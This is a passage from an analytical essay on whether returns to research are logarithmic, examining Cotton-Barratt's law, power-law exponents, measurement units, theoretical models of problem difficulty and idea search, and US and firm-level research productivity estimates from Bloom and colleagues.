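# Does research progress grow with the logarithm of cumulative effort? The evidence

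## What logarithmic returns to research would mean

Returns to research are the progress a field makes for the effort people put into it. Economists study them to explain growth. Governments and donors need at least a tacit view of them whenever they choose between a crowded field and a nearly empty one. Most writers accept that returns diminish, so that the thousandth researcher to enter a field adds less than the tenth, but they agree much less about how fast. One popular answer is that returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of a field's total effort produces about the same amount of progress. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 would then achieve about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

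The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for something close to this in the 1970s, but people who compare charitable causes mostly take it from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who in 2014 was director of research at Giving What We Can, an organisation that studies how donors can do the most good. Cotton-Barratt's "law of logarithmic returns" applies to areas that contain many different, one-off problems. Research fields are the main example, though political lobbying and industrial innovation may qualify too. The law holds "over a reasonable range" of resources, works less well near the beginning or end of a field, and assumes that no single discovery dwarfs the others.

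In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) wrote that the logarithmic form is often a reasonable first approximation, and supported this with examples and a theoretical argument based on how the difficulty of problems varies. The examples, given in *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), are drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the historical progress of research. They differ in how directly they bear on research. An experience curve, for instance, relates a product's cost to how many units manufacturers have made, so production has to stand in for research effort.

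If returns are logarithmic, the marginal return, meaning the progress from one more unit of effort, is inversely proportional to the effort already made. A field with ten times the past effort has a tenth of the marginal return, provided that doubling the effort produces the same progress in both fields. Under that assumption, a donor can compare two fields by adding up the effort each has already received, which is roughly how neglectedness enters the "importance, tractability and neglectedness" framework for ranking causes. Part of the appeal for Cotton-Barratt was that nobody needs to know how far through a field they are.

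### Current and cumulative effort

Current effort, S, is the research input in a given year. Cumulative effort, R, is all the input the field has received so far. The logarithmic law relates progress to R.

S is hard to count because research uses equipment and materials as well as people. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example of the usual fix, which is to divide research spending by a scientist's wage. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 "effective researchers". If it spends $80 million fifty years later, when scientists earn $80,000, it still has 1,000. The figure is the number of scientists the money could hire if it all went on salaries, so it usually exceeds the headcount.

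R depends on the history of S. If a field has had the same number of researchers for fifty years, R will take another fifty to double. If its effort has instead grown by 5% a year for a long time, R equals about twenty years of work at today's rate and doubles every fourteen years. Doubling the growing field's budget this year would increase R by 10% instead of 5%, which is much less than doubling R.

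### Three curves and one exponent

The returns curve relates total progress P to cumulative effort R, and it has three candidate shapes. Under logarithmic returns, P = a ln R, and the marginal return is a/R. Under power-law returns, P = aR^γ, and the marginal return is aγR^(γ−1), so each doubling of effort multiplies progress by the same factor, 2^γ. Under saturating exponential returns, P = C(1 − e^(−kR)), so progress approaches a ceiling C, and each unit of effort closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

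The table shows these curves from one unit of cumulative effort to sixteen. Each curve is scaled so that the first doubling brings 10 points of progress. In the saturating row, each unit of effort closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

| Returns curve | Gain, 1 to 2 | Gain, 2 to 4 | Gain, 4 to 8 | Gain, 8 to 16 | Marginal return at 16, as a share of that at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
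| Logarithmic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6% |
| Power law, γ = 0.1 | 10 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 8% |
| Power law, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 14.1 | 20 | 28.3 | 25% |
| Power law, γ = 1 (constant returns) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100% |
| Saturating exponential | 10 | 14.4 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4% |

The saturating curve's gains per doubling rise, level off and then fall sharply, so an observer who saw only the middle two doublings could easily mistake the curve for a logarithm.

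The power law with γ = 0.1 also looks nearly logarithmic, and this is no accident. Shifting and rescaling a curve does not change its shape, so R^γ can be replaced by (R^γ − 1)/γ. Since R^γ equals e^(γ ln R), it expands as 1 + γ ln R + (γ ln R)²/2 + …, and therefore

(R^γ − 1)/γ = ln R + γ(ln R)²/2 + …

As γ approaches zero, every term after the first vanishes and only ln R remains. At R = 10, where ln R is 2.30, the expression comes to 4.32 for γ = 0.5, 2.59 for γ = 0.1 and 2.33 for γ = 0.01. (Putting γ = 0 straight into R^γ gives a flat line, which is why the subtraction and division are needed.)

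Logarithmic returns are therefore one member of the power-law family, and testing for them means estimating the returns exponent, γ. Returns are constant when γ is one and logarithmic when it is zero. When γ is negative, returns diminish even faster and progress approaches a ceiling. How small γ must be before the difference from logarithmic returns stops mattering depends on the range of effort considered. With γ = 0.1, the power law is only 12% above the logarithm after a tenfold increase in effort, but more than twice as high after a millionfold increase.

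Funders already use quite different values of γ. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same family of functions using η, which equals 1 − γ. According to the post, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy thought of returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic "by default", yet in 2021 it modelled returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell with η = 0.375, or γ = 0.625. With that value, a tenfold increase in spending leaves the marginal return at 42% of its old value, compared with 10% under a logarithm. GiveWell's money mostly buys things other than research, so the number is not evidence about research fields, but it does show that the logarithm is a modelling choice. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* cites Michael Dickens, who argued in 2016 that neither animal advocacy nor work on existential risk had shown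 any detectable diminishing returns, which corresponds to a γ of about one.

A logarithmic relationship also cannot hold down to zero effort, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The curve has to start from some positive amount of effort. A commenter on the Forum post noted that if η is one or more, the first work in an untouched field produces infinite value. The curve also has no upper limit, although some fields do run out of problems. Cotton-Barratt's "reasonable range" is meant to exclude both extremes.

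How much the value of γ matters depends on what the law is used for. An early application, Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014), estimated that the world spends about $600 billion a year on medical research and that this yields about 2 million quality-adjusted life years (a year of life in full health counts as one). Someone would probably make most discoveries eventually, so extra money today mainly brings progress forward, and the benefit fades as the field grows. With logarithmic returns, it fades at the same rate as funding grows, which the post assumed to be 3% a year. The benefits over all future years then add up to about 33 times the first year's, and the cost of a quality-adjusted life year is roughly $8,500.

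With γ = 0.5 in the same calculation, the benefit fades at 1.5% a year, the multiplier doubles to 67, and the cost halves. This is a modest change, well within the post's rough interval of $2,000 to $36,000. The choice of γ matters far more when comparing fields of very different sizes. If one field has had a hundred times the effort of another, its marginal return is a hundredth of the smaller field's under the logarithm, but a tenth with γ = 0.5.

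### A straight line in time

People have to infer a returns curve, usually from a record of progress over the years and a rough estimate of how the number of researchers grew. If current effort has grown exponentially at a rate g for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so ln R rises by g every year. Under logarithmic returns, progress then rises by the same amount, ag, every year. Progress plotted against time is a straight line, even though the number of researchers is growing exponentially.

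Under a power law, progress instead grows exponentially, at the rate γg. If effort grows by 5% a year and γ is 0.5, progress grows by 2.5% a year and doubles about every 28 years. Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort therefore gives an estimate of γ.

Straight lines of this kind are common. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found steady progress alongside fast-growing research effort in one area after another. Many people at a conference about their work saw this as a problem to fix. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog post *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) after the conference, thought that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the "null hypothesis", because the alternative leads to absurdities. Psychology began with perhaps ten people, who produced perhaps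 ten insights worthy of a textbook. It now has about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, and nobody expects them to produce a hundred thousand such insights per generation. Similarly, economic growth was about 2% a year in 1930. If it had scaled with the number of researchers, which has since risen 25-fold, it would now be 50%.

These are good arguments against γ = 1, but it is less clear that they favour γ = 0 over the values in between. If cumulative effort in psychology grew as much as its workforce did, γ = 0.5 would imply about a thousand textbook insights per generation, while a logarithm would imply ten. Choosing between them would require counting the insights, which Alexander does not do. The growth example is stronger, because γ = 0.5 would imply growth of 10% a year today, which is also plainly false. But that example measures progress as a percentage, and this choice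 of measure matters a great deal.

Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument about mathematics in *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)*. He reasons that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their numbers grow exponentially, so returns to mathematical effort must be roughly logarithmic. This inference also requires the stock of open conjectures to stay about the same size, because otherwise a constant percentage would not be a constant number of proofs.

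A straight line of progress over time is evidence of logarithmic returns only if effort grew at a steady exponential rate over the same period. If a field's workforce stopped growing, logarithmic returns would mean that each further year added less progress than the one before, so the line would start to flatten.

### The problem of units

The same data can correctly be described as showing accelerating progress or logarithmic returns, depending on how progress is measured. Suppose cumulative effort in a hypothetical field of battery research doubles every decade. The best battery stores 100 watt-hours per kilogram at the start, then 141, 200, 283 and 400 at the end of each of the next four decades. Measured in watt-hours per kilogram, the gains are 41, 59, 83 and 117, so progress is speeding up, following a power law with γ = 0.5. Measured as percentage growth, the gain is 41% every decade,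 so returns are logarithmic because each doubling of effort produces the same gain.

If the technology level A follows a power law in cumulative effort R, A = cR^γ, then ln A = ln c + γ ln R. The logarithm of the level is therefore a logarithmic function of effort, with slope γ, for any positive γ. A technology with γ = 2, whose level quadruples with each doubling of effort, has steeply increasing returns in its own units but logarithmic returns in percentage terms. So a finding of logarithmic returns in percentage terms does not show that returns diminish in the technology's own units. Conversely, if the level itself is logarithmic in effort and rises from 100 to 110, 120 and 130 over successive doublings, the percentage gains shrink from 10 to 9.1 to 8.3, and returns measured in percentages diminish faster than a logarithm.

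Some disputes about research productivity depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In Clancy's example of American corn, research effort stayed roughly level between 1980 and 2008 while yields rose by a fairly consistent 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Returns were constant in bushels, but percentage growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%, so research had become less productive by the measure that Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb prefer. Experience curves, which were among Cotton-Barratt's original examples, have the same ambiguity. They describe a cost that falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of production, which is a power law if the cost is measured in dollars and logarithmic only if the decline is measured in percentages.

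Many people at the conference objected to Webb that it was unfair to compare percentage gains in transistors with absolute numbers of researchers. Webb replied, according to Slate Star Codex, that a discovery naturally comes as a percentage. A new material that lets engineers fit 5% more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. Clancy traces the convention of measuring progress in percentages to growth theory, where steady percentage growth in technology sustains steady percentage growth in income per head.

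Both are reasonable grounds for an economist, but they concern how discoveries work and how economies grow, while a donor wants to know what the progress is worth, which can be different. An extra year of healthy life is worth about as much to someone who expected to reach 80 as to someone who expected to reach 60, so in medicine the level seems a better unit than the percentage change, and Giving What We Can did its calculation in life years. The case for percentages is stronger for transistors, though it depends on a guess about how much users benefit from a chip with twice as many. An estimate of γ means little unless its author states which unit it uses.

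## Theoretical reasons to expect logarithmic returns

Several simple models of research lead to logarithmic returns or something close to them. One starts from the difficulty of problems, another from the cost-effectiveness of projects, and a third from the quality of ideas. In each model, γ depends on how that quantity is distributed, so the strength of the case for logarithmic returns depends on how good the guess about the distribution is.

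### One problem of unknown difficulty

The simplest model has a single problem with a fixed difficulty, D. Solving it takes D units of effort, and any less achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt had in mind one-off questions, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty people cannot guess even to within a factor of ten.

Suppose someone thinks D lies between x and y, and considers every doubling within that range equally likely to contain it. In other words, their distribution for D is uniform on a log scale. The chance that cumulative effort R is enough to solve the problem is then

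ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

and each doubling of R raises it by ln 2 / ln(y/x). If the range runs from 1 to 1,000,000 units, that is 0.69/13.8, or about 5%. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 has a 5% chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 10 to 20.

That 5% is the chance estimated before any work starts. If the problem is still open after 1,000 units, the bottom half of the range (on the log scale) is ruled out, and the next doubling has a 10% chance of solving it. The chance keeps rising, to 50% for the doubling from 250,000 to 500,000 and 100% for the last one. It reaches 100% because we assumed that the problem cannot take more than a million units. If there is instead a 20% chance that the problem has no solution at all, the doubling from 1,000 has a 4% chance when estimated in advance, or 7% if the problem is still open by then. The last doubling has only a 17% chance if the problem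 is still open when it begins.

For an open problem, one more unit of effort succeeds with probability 1/(R ln(y/R)). The upper limit y is the hardest to guess, but it matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt applied a version of this formula to fusion, assuming that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times today's. Under these assumptions, an extra dollar is worth about $22. If the same 50% chance required 10,000 times today's effort, that value would only halve, to $11.

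A log-uniform distribution is convenient, but other distributions give somewhat different curves. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) argued for using a Pareto distribution to estimate the time until researchers see a clear path to human-level AI. They based this partly on dimensional analysis, since someone with no idea of a problem's scale should not use a distribution with a built-in scale. If difficulty has a Pareto distribution, the chance that a problem is still open after effort R is (x/R)^α, so the chance that it has been solved is 1 − (x/R)^α. This is a power-law returns curve with γ = −α. With α = 0.15, each doubling of effort has about a 10% chance of solving a problem that is still open, and returns diminish slightly faster than a logarithm.

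Cotton-Barratt left open what happens if difficulty follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on the log scale. Suppose the median difficulty is 1,000 units and the standard deviation is one and a half orders of magnitude. Before work starts, the chance that the problem will be solved during a given doubling of effort is 8% for the doubling that starts at 1,000 units, 6% at 10,000, 3% at 100,000 and 1% at a million. The logarithm is a fair approximation within about a factor of ten of the median, but much too optimistic far above it.

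Research success also depends on luck, which a fixed D leaves out. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a solver who divides effort among several approaches, some valid and some flawed. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a random time, which tends to come sooner if the problem is easy. A solver who knows how hard the problem is does best by putting the same effort into each new approach before moving on. The chance of success per unit of effort then stays roughly constant, so the total chance follows a saturating exponential.

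Wu's solver does not know the difficulty but considers only two levels, which gives roughly a weighted average of two such exponentials, not a logarithm. With many levels spread evenly on a log scale, the average would be close to a logarithm over the middle of the range. Luck therefore smooths the log-uniform model at the ends of its range without changing γ much.

### A field of many problems

For a single problem, the logarithm describes the progress someone expects, while actual progress is zero until effort reaches D and complete afterwards. Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field with many problems the logarithm can also describe actual progress, given three assumptions. The problems' difficulties must be spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, a solution's value must have little to do with how hard it is to find, and no single solution can be worth far more than the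 next best.

A field might have twenty problems that take about 10 units of effort each, twenty that take about 100, and twenty that take about 1,000. The three groups would take 200, 2,000 and 20,000 units in total, but have the same value on average. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in effort lets them solve one more group, so returns are logarithmic.

Researchers can follow this order only if they know how difficult each problem is. If they also knew the benefits, they would do better to start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If they knew nothing, they might work on every problem equally at once. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to fall somewhere between these last two cases. Choosing by the ratio still gives roughly logarithmic returns, as long as benefits vary much less than difficulties do. Working on everything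 at once also solves the easiest problems first, but it gives a slightly different curve, because each solved problem leaves fewer to spread the effort over.

Cotton-Barratt checked the size of this effect in a spreadsheet. The imaginary field has 100 equally valuable problems, of which the first takes 1 unit and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. The hardest takes 125 units and the whole field about 2,610. If researchers take the easiest first, the number they have solved after effort R is

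ln(1 + R/20) / ln 1.05

This is almost a straight line for the first few units and almost a logarithm once R is well above 20.

If researchers instead work on everything at once, they have solved 16 problems after 200 units and 58 after 1,000. The marginal return falls by a factor of about 4 between those points, compared with 5 if returns were logarithmic. By 2,000 units they have solved 81 problems, and the marginal return has fallen by a further factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. The returns exponent γ is about 0.14 over the first stretch and 0.5 over the second. Cotton-Barratt then extended the list to 200 problems, which makes the hardest about 16,000 times as hard as the easiest. With the longer list, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, so γ was below 0.1.

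The departure from a logarithm is therefore large only when a field is running out of problems. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often, because research usually raises new questions faster than it settles old ones, though the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics may be an exception. But the argument for logarithmic returns assumes a fixed list of problems, which a field does not have if new questions keep appearing. If many of the new questions are easy, returns will diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies.

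### When the assumptions fail

A small extension of the model shows how sensitive γ is to the assumptions. Suppose researchers take the easiest problems first. Let the number of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty grow as D^s, and let the value of each solution grow as D^b. The problems around difficulty D then have a total cost proportional to D^(1+s) and a total value proportional to D^(s+b), so

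γ = (s + b) / (1 + s)

Cotton-Barratt's assumptions amount to s = 0 and b = 0. The table shows the effect of modest departures from them.

| For each tenfold increase in difficulty | γ |
|---|---|
| Same number of problems, same value each | 0 |
| Twice as many problems, same value each | 0.23 |
| Ten times as many problems, same value each | 0.5 |
| Half as many problems, same value each | −0.43 |
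| Same number of problems, each worth twice as much | 0.30 |
| Same number of problems, each worth half as much | −0.30 |

A problem that is ten times as hard as another and worth twice as much would not seem unusual, yet a field full of such problems has γ = 0.3. In that field, a hundredfold increase in effort would cut the marginal return to 1/25 of its old value, rather than the 1/100 implied by logarithmic returns.

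There are reasons to expect benefit and difficulty to be related. In the model in *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024), a question's novelty determines both how hard it is to answer and how much the answer is worth. But the benefit does not always rise with novelty, so benefit and difficulty could be positively or negatively correlated. Cotton-Barratt thought the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits, which would make γ negative.

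The other assumptions can also fail. If all 100 problems in the spreadsheet took about 26 units each, solving them one at a time would give constant returns until the list ran out. Working on all of them at once would yield nothing for about 2,600 units, when they would all be solved together. And if one discovery is worth more than all the others combined, most of the field's progress will come in a single jump. Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model for such fields.

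Problems can also depend on each other, which none of the selection rules allows for. A solution often gives researchers a tool for the next problem. If each solution in the spreadsheet example made all the remaining problems easier by a factor of 1.05, this would cancel the 5% increase from one problem to the next, so every problem would take 1 unit and returns would be constant. Dependence can also slow a field down, if researchers must solve a hard problem before they can start on a set of easy ones.

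### Opportunities with a Pareto distribution

A grantmaker may care less about the difficulty of problems than about how much money the available projects can absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness. Suppose the amount that projects better than q can absorb is proportional to q^(−τ), which is a Pareto distribution. If the grantmaker funds the best projects first, then after spending E the marginal project has a cost-effectiveness proportional to E^(−1/τ). This is the marginal return of a power law with

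γ = 1 − 1/τ

so returns are logarithmic when τ = 1. (Economists call this family of curves isoelastic, because a given percentage increase in spending always lowers the marginal return by the same percentage.)

People who run grant programmes could try to find out whether τ is 1. If it is, accepting projects half as cost-effective as their current minimum would let them spend exactly twice as much in total. The spreadsheet field has this property when researchers start with the easiest problems, because accepting problems twice as hard roughly doubles the total effort they can spend on the list. With Open Philanthropy's figure of γ = 0.625 for GiveWell, τ is 2.67, and halving the minimum allows more than six times as much spending. For research funding, τ could well be above 1, because there may be few important breakthroughs waiting, but a funder who advertises will find plenty of mediocre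 projects.

### Searching for the best idea

The models so far add up the value of every solution. In much applied research, however, only the best idea counts, because a farmer who has the best seed has no use for the second best. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models this kind of research as repeated draws from a fixed distribution of ideas, to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

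If each unit of effort produces one idea, the number of record-breaking ideas grows logarithmically, whatever the distribution of idea quality. The second idea has a one in two chance of being better than the first, and the Nth has a one in N chance of being the best so far. The expected number of records after N ideas is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is close to ln N + 0.58. A thousand ideas give about 7.5 records and a million give about 14.4. This is the most general argument for a logarithm in the literature, but it covers only the number of improvements, not their size.

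The size depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good ideas become rare. Let T(q) be the chance that a single idea is better than q. Among N ideas, N × T(q) will on average be better than q, so the best of them will usually be near the point where N × T(q) = 1. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a precise version of this for any continuous distribution. Setting T(q) = 1/N and solving for q gives the growth of the best idea:

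- With an exponential tail, T(q) = e^(−q), so the best idea is ln N.
- With a Pareto tail, T(q) = q^(−κ), so the best idea is N^(1/κ).
- With a normal distribution, T(q) falls roughly as e^(−q²/2), so the best idea is roughly √(2 ln N).
- With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, T(q) = 1 − q, so the best idea is 1 − 1/N.

The table gives the typical best idea in each case. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

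| Distribution of idea quality | 1,000 ideas | 1 million ideas | 1 billion ideas | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, κ = 5 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 63 | 0.2 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | just below 0 |
| Even between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | −1 |

Returns are exactly logarithmic only if the distribution of quality has an exponential tail. A normal distribution comes close, with each thousandfold increase in effort adding a little less than the one before. If quality has a ceiling, returns diminish sharply.

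The Pareto case is also logarithmic if progress is measured in percentages, as is true of any power law. Kortum showed in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an earlier version of the paper, that the Pareto is the only distribution for which the average percentage improvement from a new record stays the same however advanced the technology already is. He therefore needed a Pareto tail to explain steady percentage growth. He also noted that econometric estimates of the exponent for the level of productivity (γ here) were generally below 0.1.

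Jones questions another of the model's assumptions, that each unit of effort produces one idea. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and m ingredients can make 2^m recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. If researchers add ingredients at a constant rate per unit of effort and learn the quality of every recipe that becomes possible, the number of draws doubles with each ingredient. Since ln(2^m) is m ln 2, the best draw from an exponential tail then grows in proportion to effort, and γ is 1 instead of 0. For a normal distribution, γ is 0.5. Returns remain logarithmic in this version if good ideas are even rarer, as in the Gompertz distribution that demographers use for lifespans, where the best of N draws grows as ln(ln N).

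Thirty ingredients make a billion recipes, but Jones argues that researchers could assess them all because people discard most bad combinations at once, much as chess grandmasters ignore nearly all available moves. He also cites patent counts as evidence. If each patent marks a new record and each unit of effort yields one draw, exponentially growing effort should produce a constant number of patents a year. American inventors did receive about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but they received 186,000 in 2019, when the total including foreign inventors was 390,000.

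This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of Kortum's model, because changes in patent law may have altered what a patent represents. Jones also cites a measure of "breakthrough" patents, which rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

Both economists assume that draws are independent, but recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar quality. Jones expects his results to hold if the similarity fades quickly. Mild dependence would barely affect logarithmic growth. If only one draw in ten brought anything new, the quality of the best idea from an exponential tail would grow as ln(N/10), which is ln N minus 2.3, so every doubling of N would still add the same amount.

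The search model therefore allows for logarithmic returns but does not make them especially likely. Its conclusion depends on the rarest and best ideas, which nobody has found yet, and on whether effort produces single draws or new ingredients to combine.

### Expected and observed returns

Progress on one problem is a single step, from unsolved to solved, so its history can neither confirm nor refute a logarithmic expectation. Testing the log-uniform model would require collecting many problems and comparing how much effort each one took, or at least how long it stayed open. The models of fields and of searches can be tested against a single field's history, so data on industries and technologies are mainly evidence about those models. A field's returns could turn out sharply irregular even if a logarithm was the best forecast anyone could have made.

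This suggests a more modest defence of the law, as a prior for people who know very little about a problem. Cotton-Barratt offers the log-uniform model as a starting point for cases where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. A log-uniform prior from 1 to 1,000,000 units meets this condition, with about 17% of the probability in each tenfold range. Spreading the probability evenly over D itself would give constant returns, but it would require much more confidence about how hard the problem is, because 90% of the probability would lie between 100,000 and 1,000,000 units.

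People who do know something about a problem should use that knowledge. If a project includes 1,000 units of unavoidable routine work, the first few hundred units of effort cannot finish it. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that point. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but anyone who knew what it costs to run trials and supply billions of people could see that going from $1 million to $2 million had almost no chance of solving the problem, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion had a good chance. On a naive reading of the logarithm, the two doublings should have helped equally.

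## Research productivity in whole economies and firms

With a long record, people can compare past progress with past effort instead of relying on a prior. The United States economy has one from the 1930s onwards. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known analysis of this record, tests whether a constant number of researchers can keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate, as many models of economic growth assume.

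The assumption failed in almost every case studied. It would fail under either a logarithm or a power law, so its failure does not show which curve is right. Estimating γ requires knowing how quickly research became less productive as technology advanced.

### How to measure research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by current research effort, S. For an economy, technology is usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a million researchers once produced TFP growth of 2% a year, and it now takes ten million to do the same, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

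In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues call the use of percentages "just a convenient definition" and add that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

They measure effort as the number of effective researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Adjusting spending for consumer prices instead would build a decline in research productivity into the results. Suppose a country always employs 1,000 scientists, and their pay rises 2% a year faster than prices. After 35 years, its price-adjusted research spending has doubled. Research productivity would appear to have halved, even if the scientists still produced as much growth as before.

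Bloom and colleagues use the average wage of people with at least four years of college. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented, so the average wage may have risen more slowly than the pay of a scientist of fixed ability. The method would then count too many effective researchers in recent years. They therefore repeated the analysis in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) with a wage that grew one percentage point a year faster, and again with GDP per person in place of the wage. Research productivity in the whole economy then fell by 4.1% or 4.4% a year, compared with 5.1% in the main analysis.

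### The United States since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues measured TFP growth using official figures from 1950 onwards and the economist Robert Gordon's estimates for the 1930s and 1940s. They measured research spending using national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, music, books and films. A narrower series without these extras and a simple count of American researchers gave similar results.

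Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Even if TFP growth had stayed constant, the rise in effort would have meant a 23-fold fall in research productivity. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. At 5.1% a year, research productivity halves about every fourteen years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

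TFP is a crude measure of what research achieves, because it also rises when workers and capital move to more productive uses. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) attributes about 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual TFP growth since the 1950s to better allocation, mainly because declining discrimination let more women and Black Americans into jobs that suited them. Jones stresses that this number is uncertain. If it is right, the contribution of ideas to growth was about a quarter smaller than total TFP growth.

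### Individual firms

Economy-wide data could be misleading if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Research effort and research productivity per product might then both be constant. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies.

They began with 15,128 firms that had reported some R&D spending since 1980. They measured progress by each firm's average annual growth over a decade in sales, stock market value, employment and sales per worker. Each firm in the sample needed at least three annual growth figures in a decade and had to appear in two consecutive decades. They dropped decades in which a firm shrank, since innovation does not cause negative growth, and left out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis.

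The table gives the results when sales growth is the measure of progress.

| Firms followed for | Number of firms | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decades | 1,712 | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Three decades | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold |
| Four decades | 149 | 13.7-fold | 40.3-fold |

These averages give more weight to firms with more researchers, and individual firms varied widely. Research productivity rose in 22% of the firms in the two-decade sample and 12% of those in the three-decade sample. It stayed roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year, in fewer than 5% of firms in every sample.

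The fall in research productivity does not seem to come from excluding shrinking firms. When Bloom and colleagues counted every growth rate below 1% as 1% instead of dropping the firm, the three-decade sample doubled to 986 firms, and research productivity still fell 7.9-fold.

A larger problem is that sales are a poor measure of technology. A small company with a successful new product can grow by 50% a year, but it will slow down as it runs out of new customers, however good its laboratory is. A firm can also gain sales by taking them from a rival. The firm data are therefore good evidence against constant research productivity within firms, but weak evidence about γ.

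### From research productivity to a returns curve

Bloom and colleagues interpret their results with an equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the technology level, S is current effort, α is a constant and β is the diminishing-returns parameter. When A rises by 1%, research productivity falls by about β%. Bloom and colleagues were testing the assumption that β is zero.

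The estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity fell divided by the rate at which technology grew. The working paper gave a β of 3.4 for the US economy. β is about 3.1 using the published decline of 5.1% a year and the TFP growth of about 1.65% a year implied by the appendix.

The equation describes growth in a single year, so it has to be integrated to give a returns curve. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β gives

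A^(β−1) × dA/dt = αS

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides over time turns current effort S into cumulative effort R, so

A^β = A₀^β + αβR

where A₀ is the technology level at the point where the count of effort starts. This starting term soon stops mattering. If β is 3.1, it makes up only 12% of the total by the time technology has doubled. Without it,

A ≈ (αβR)^(1/β)

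This is a power law with γ = 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies technology by 2^(1/β), which is 1.23 if β is 3.4 and 1.25 if β is 3.1.

The next table applies this conversion to several of the estimates by Bloom and colleagues.

| Measure of progress | β | γ = 1/β | Effect of doubling cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TFP, 2017 working paper | 3.4 | 0.29 | × 1.23 |
| US TFP, published decline | 3.1 | 0.32 | × 1.25 |
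| US TFP, faster-growing wage | 2.5 | 0.40 | × 1.32 |
| US TFP, GDP per person instead of the wage | 2.6 | 0.38 | × 1.31 |
| Firms' sales, three decades | 1.1 | 0.91 | × 1.88 |
| Firms' employment, three decades | 1.8 | 0.56 | × 1.47 |

Firms have a lower β than the whole economy even though their research productivity fell about twice as fast. Their sales grew by about 10% a year, so research productivity fell less for each percentage point of growth. The speed at which research productivity falls is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the returns curve. Research productivity can fall steeply in a field with a high γ if effort and technology both grow quickly.

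If β is 3.1, the level of American TFP grows as a power of cumulative research effort. As with any power law, the logarithm of TFP then grows with the logarithm of effort. The level itself would grow logarithmically only if β were infinite.

The value of β also determines how long extra research keeps growth high. In an example from Jones, a permanent increase in research raises TFP growth from 1% a year to 2%, and growth then drifts back towards 1%. With β = 3, half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years. With β = 1 this takes 41 years, and with β = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, it takes 203 years.

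### Researchers who duplicate each other's work

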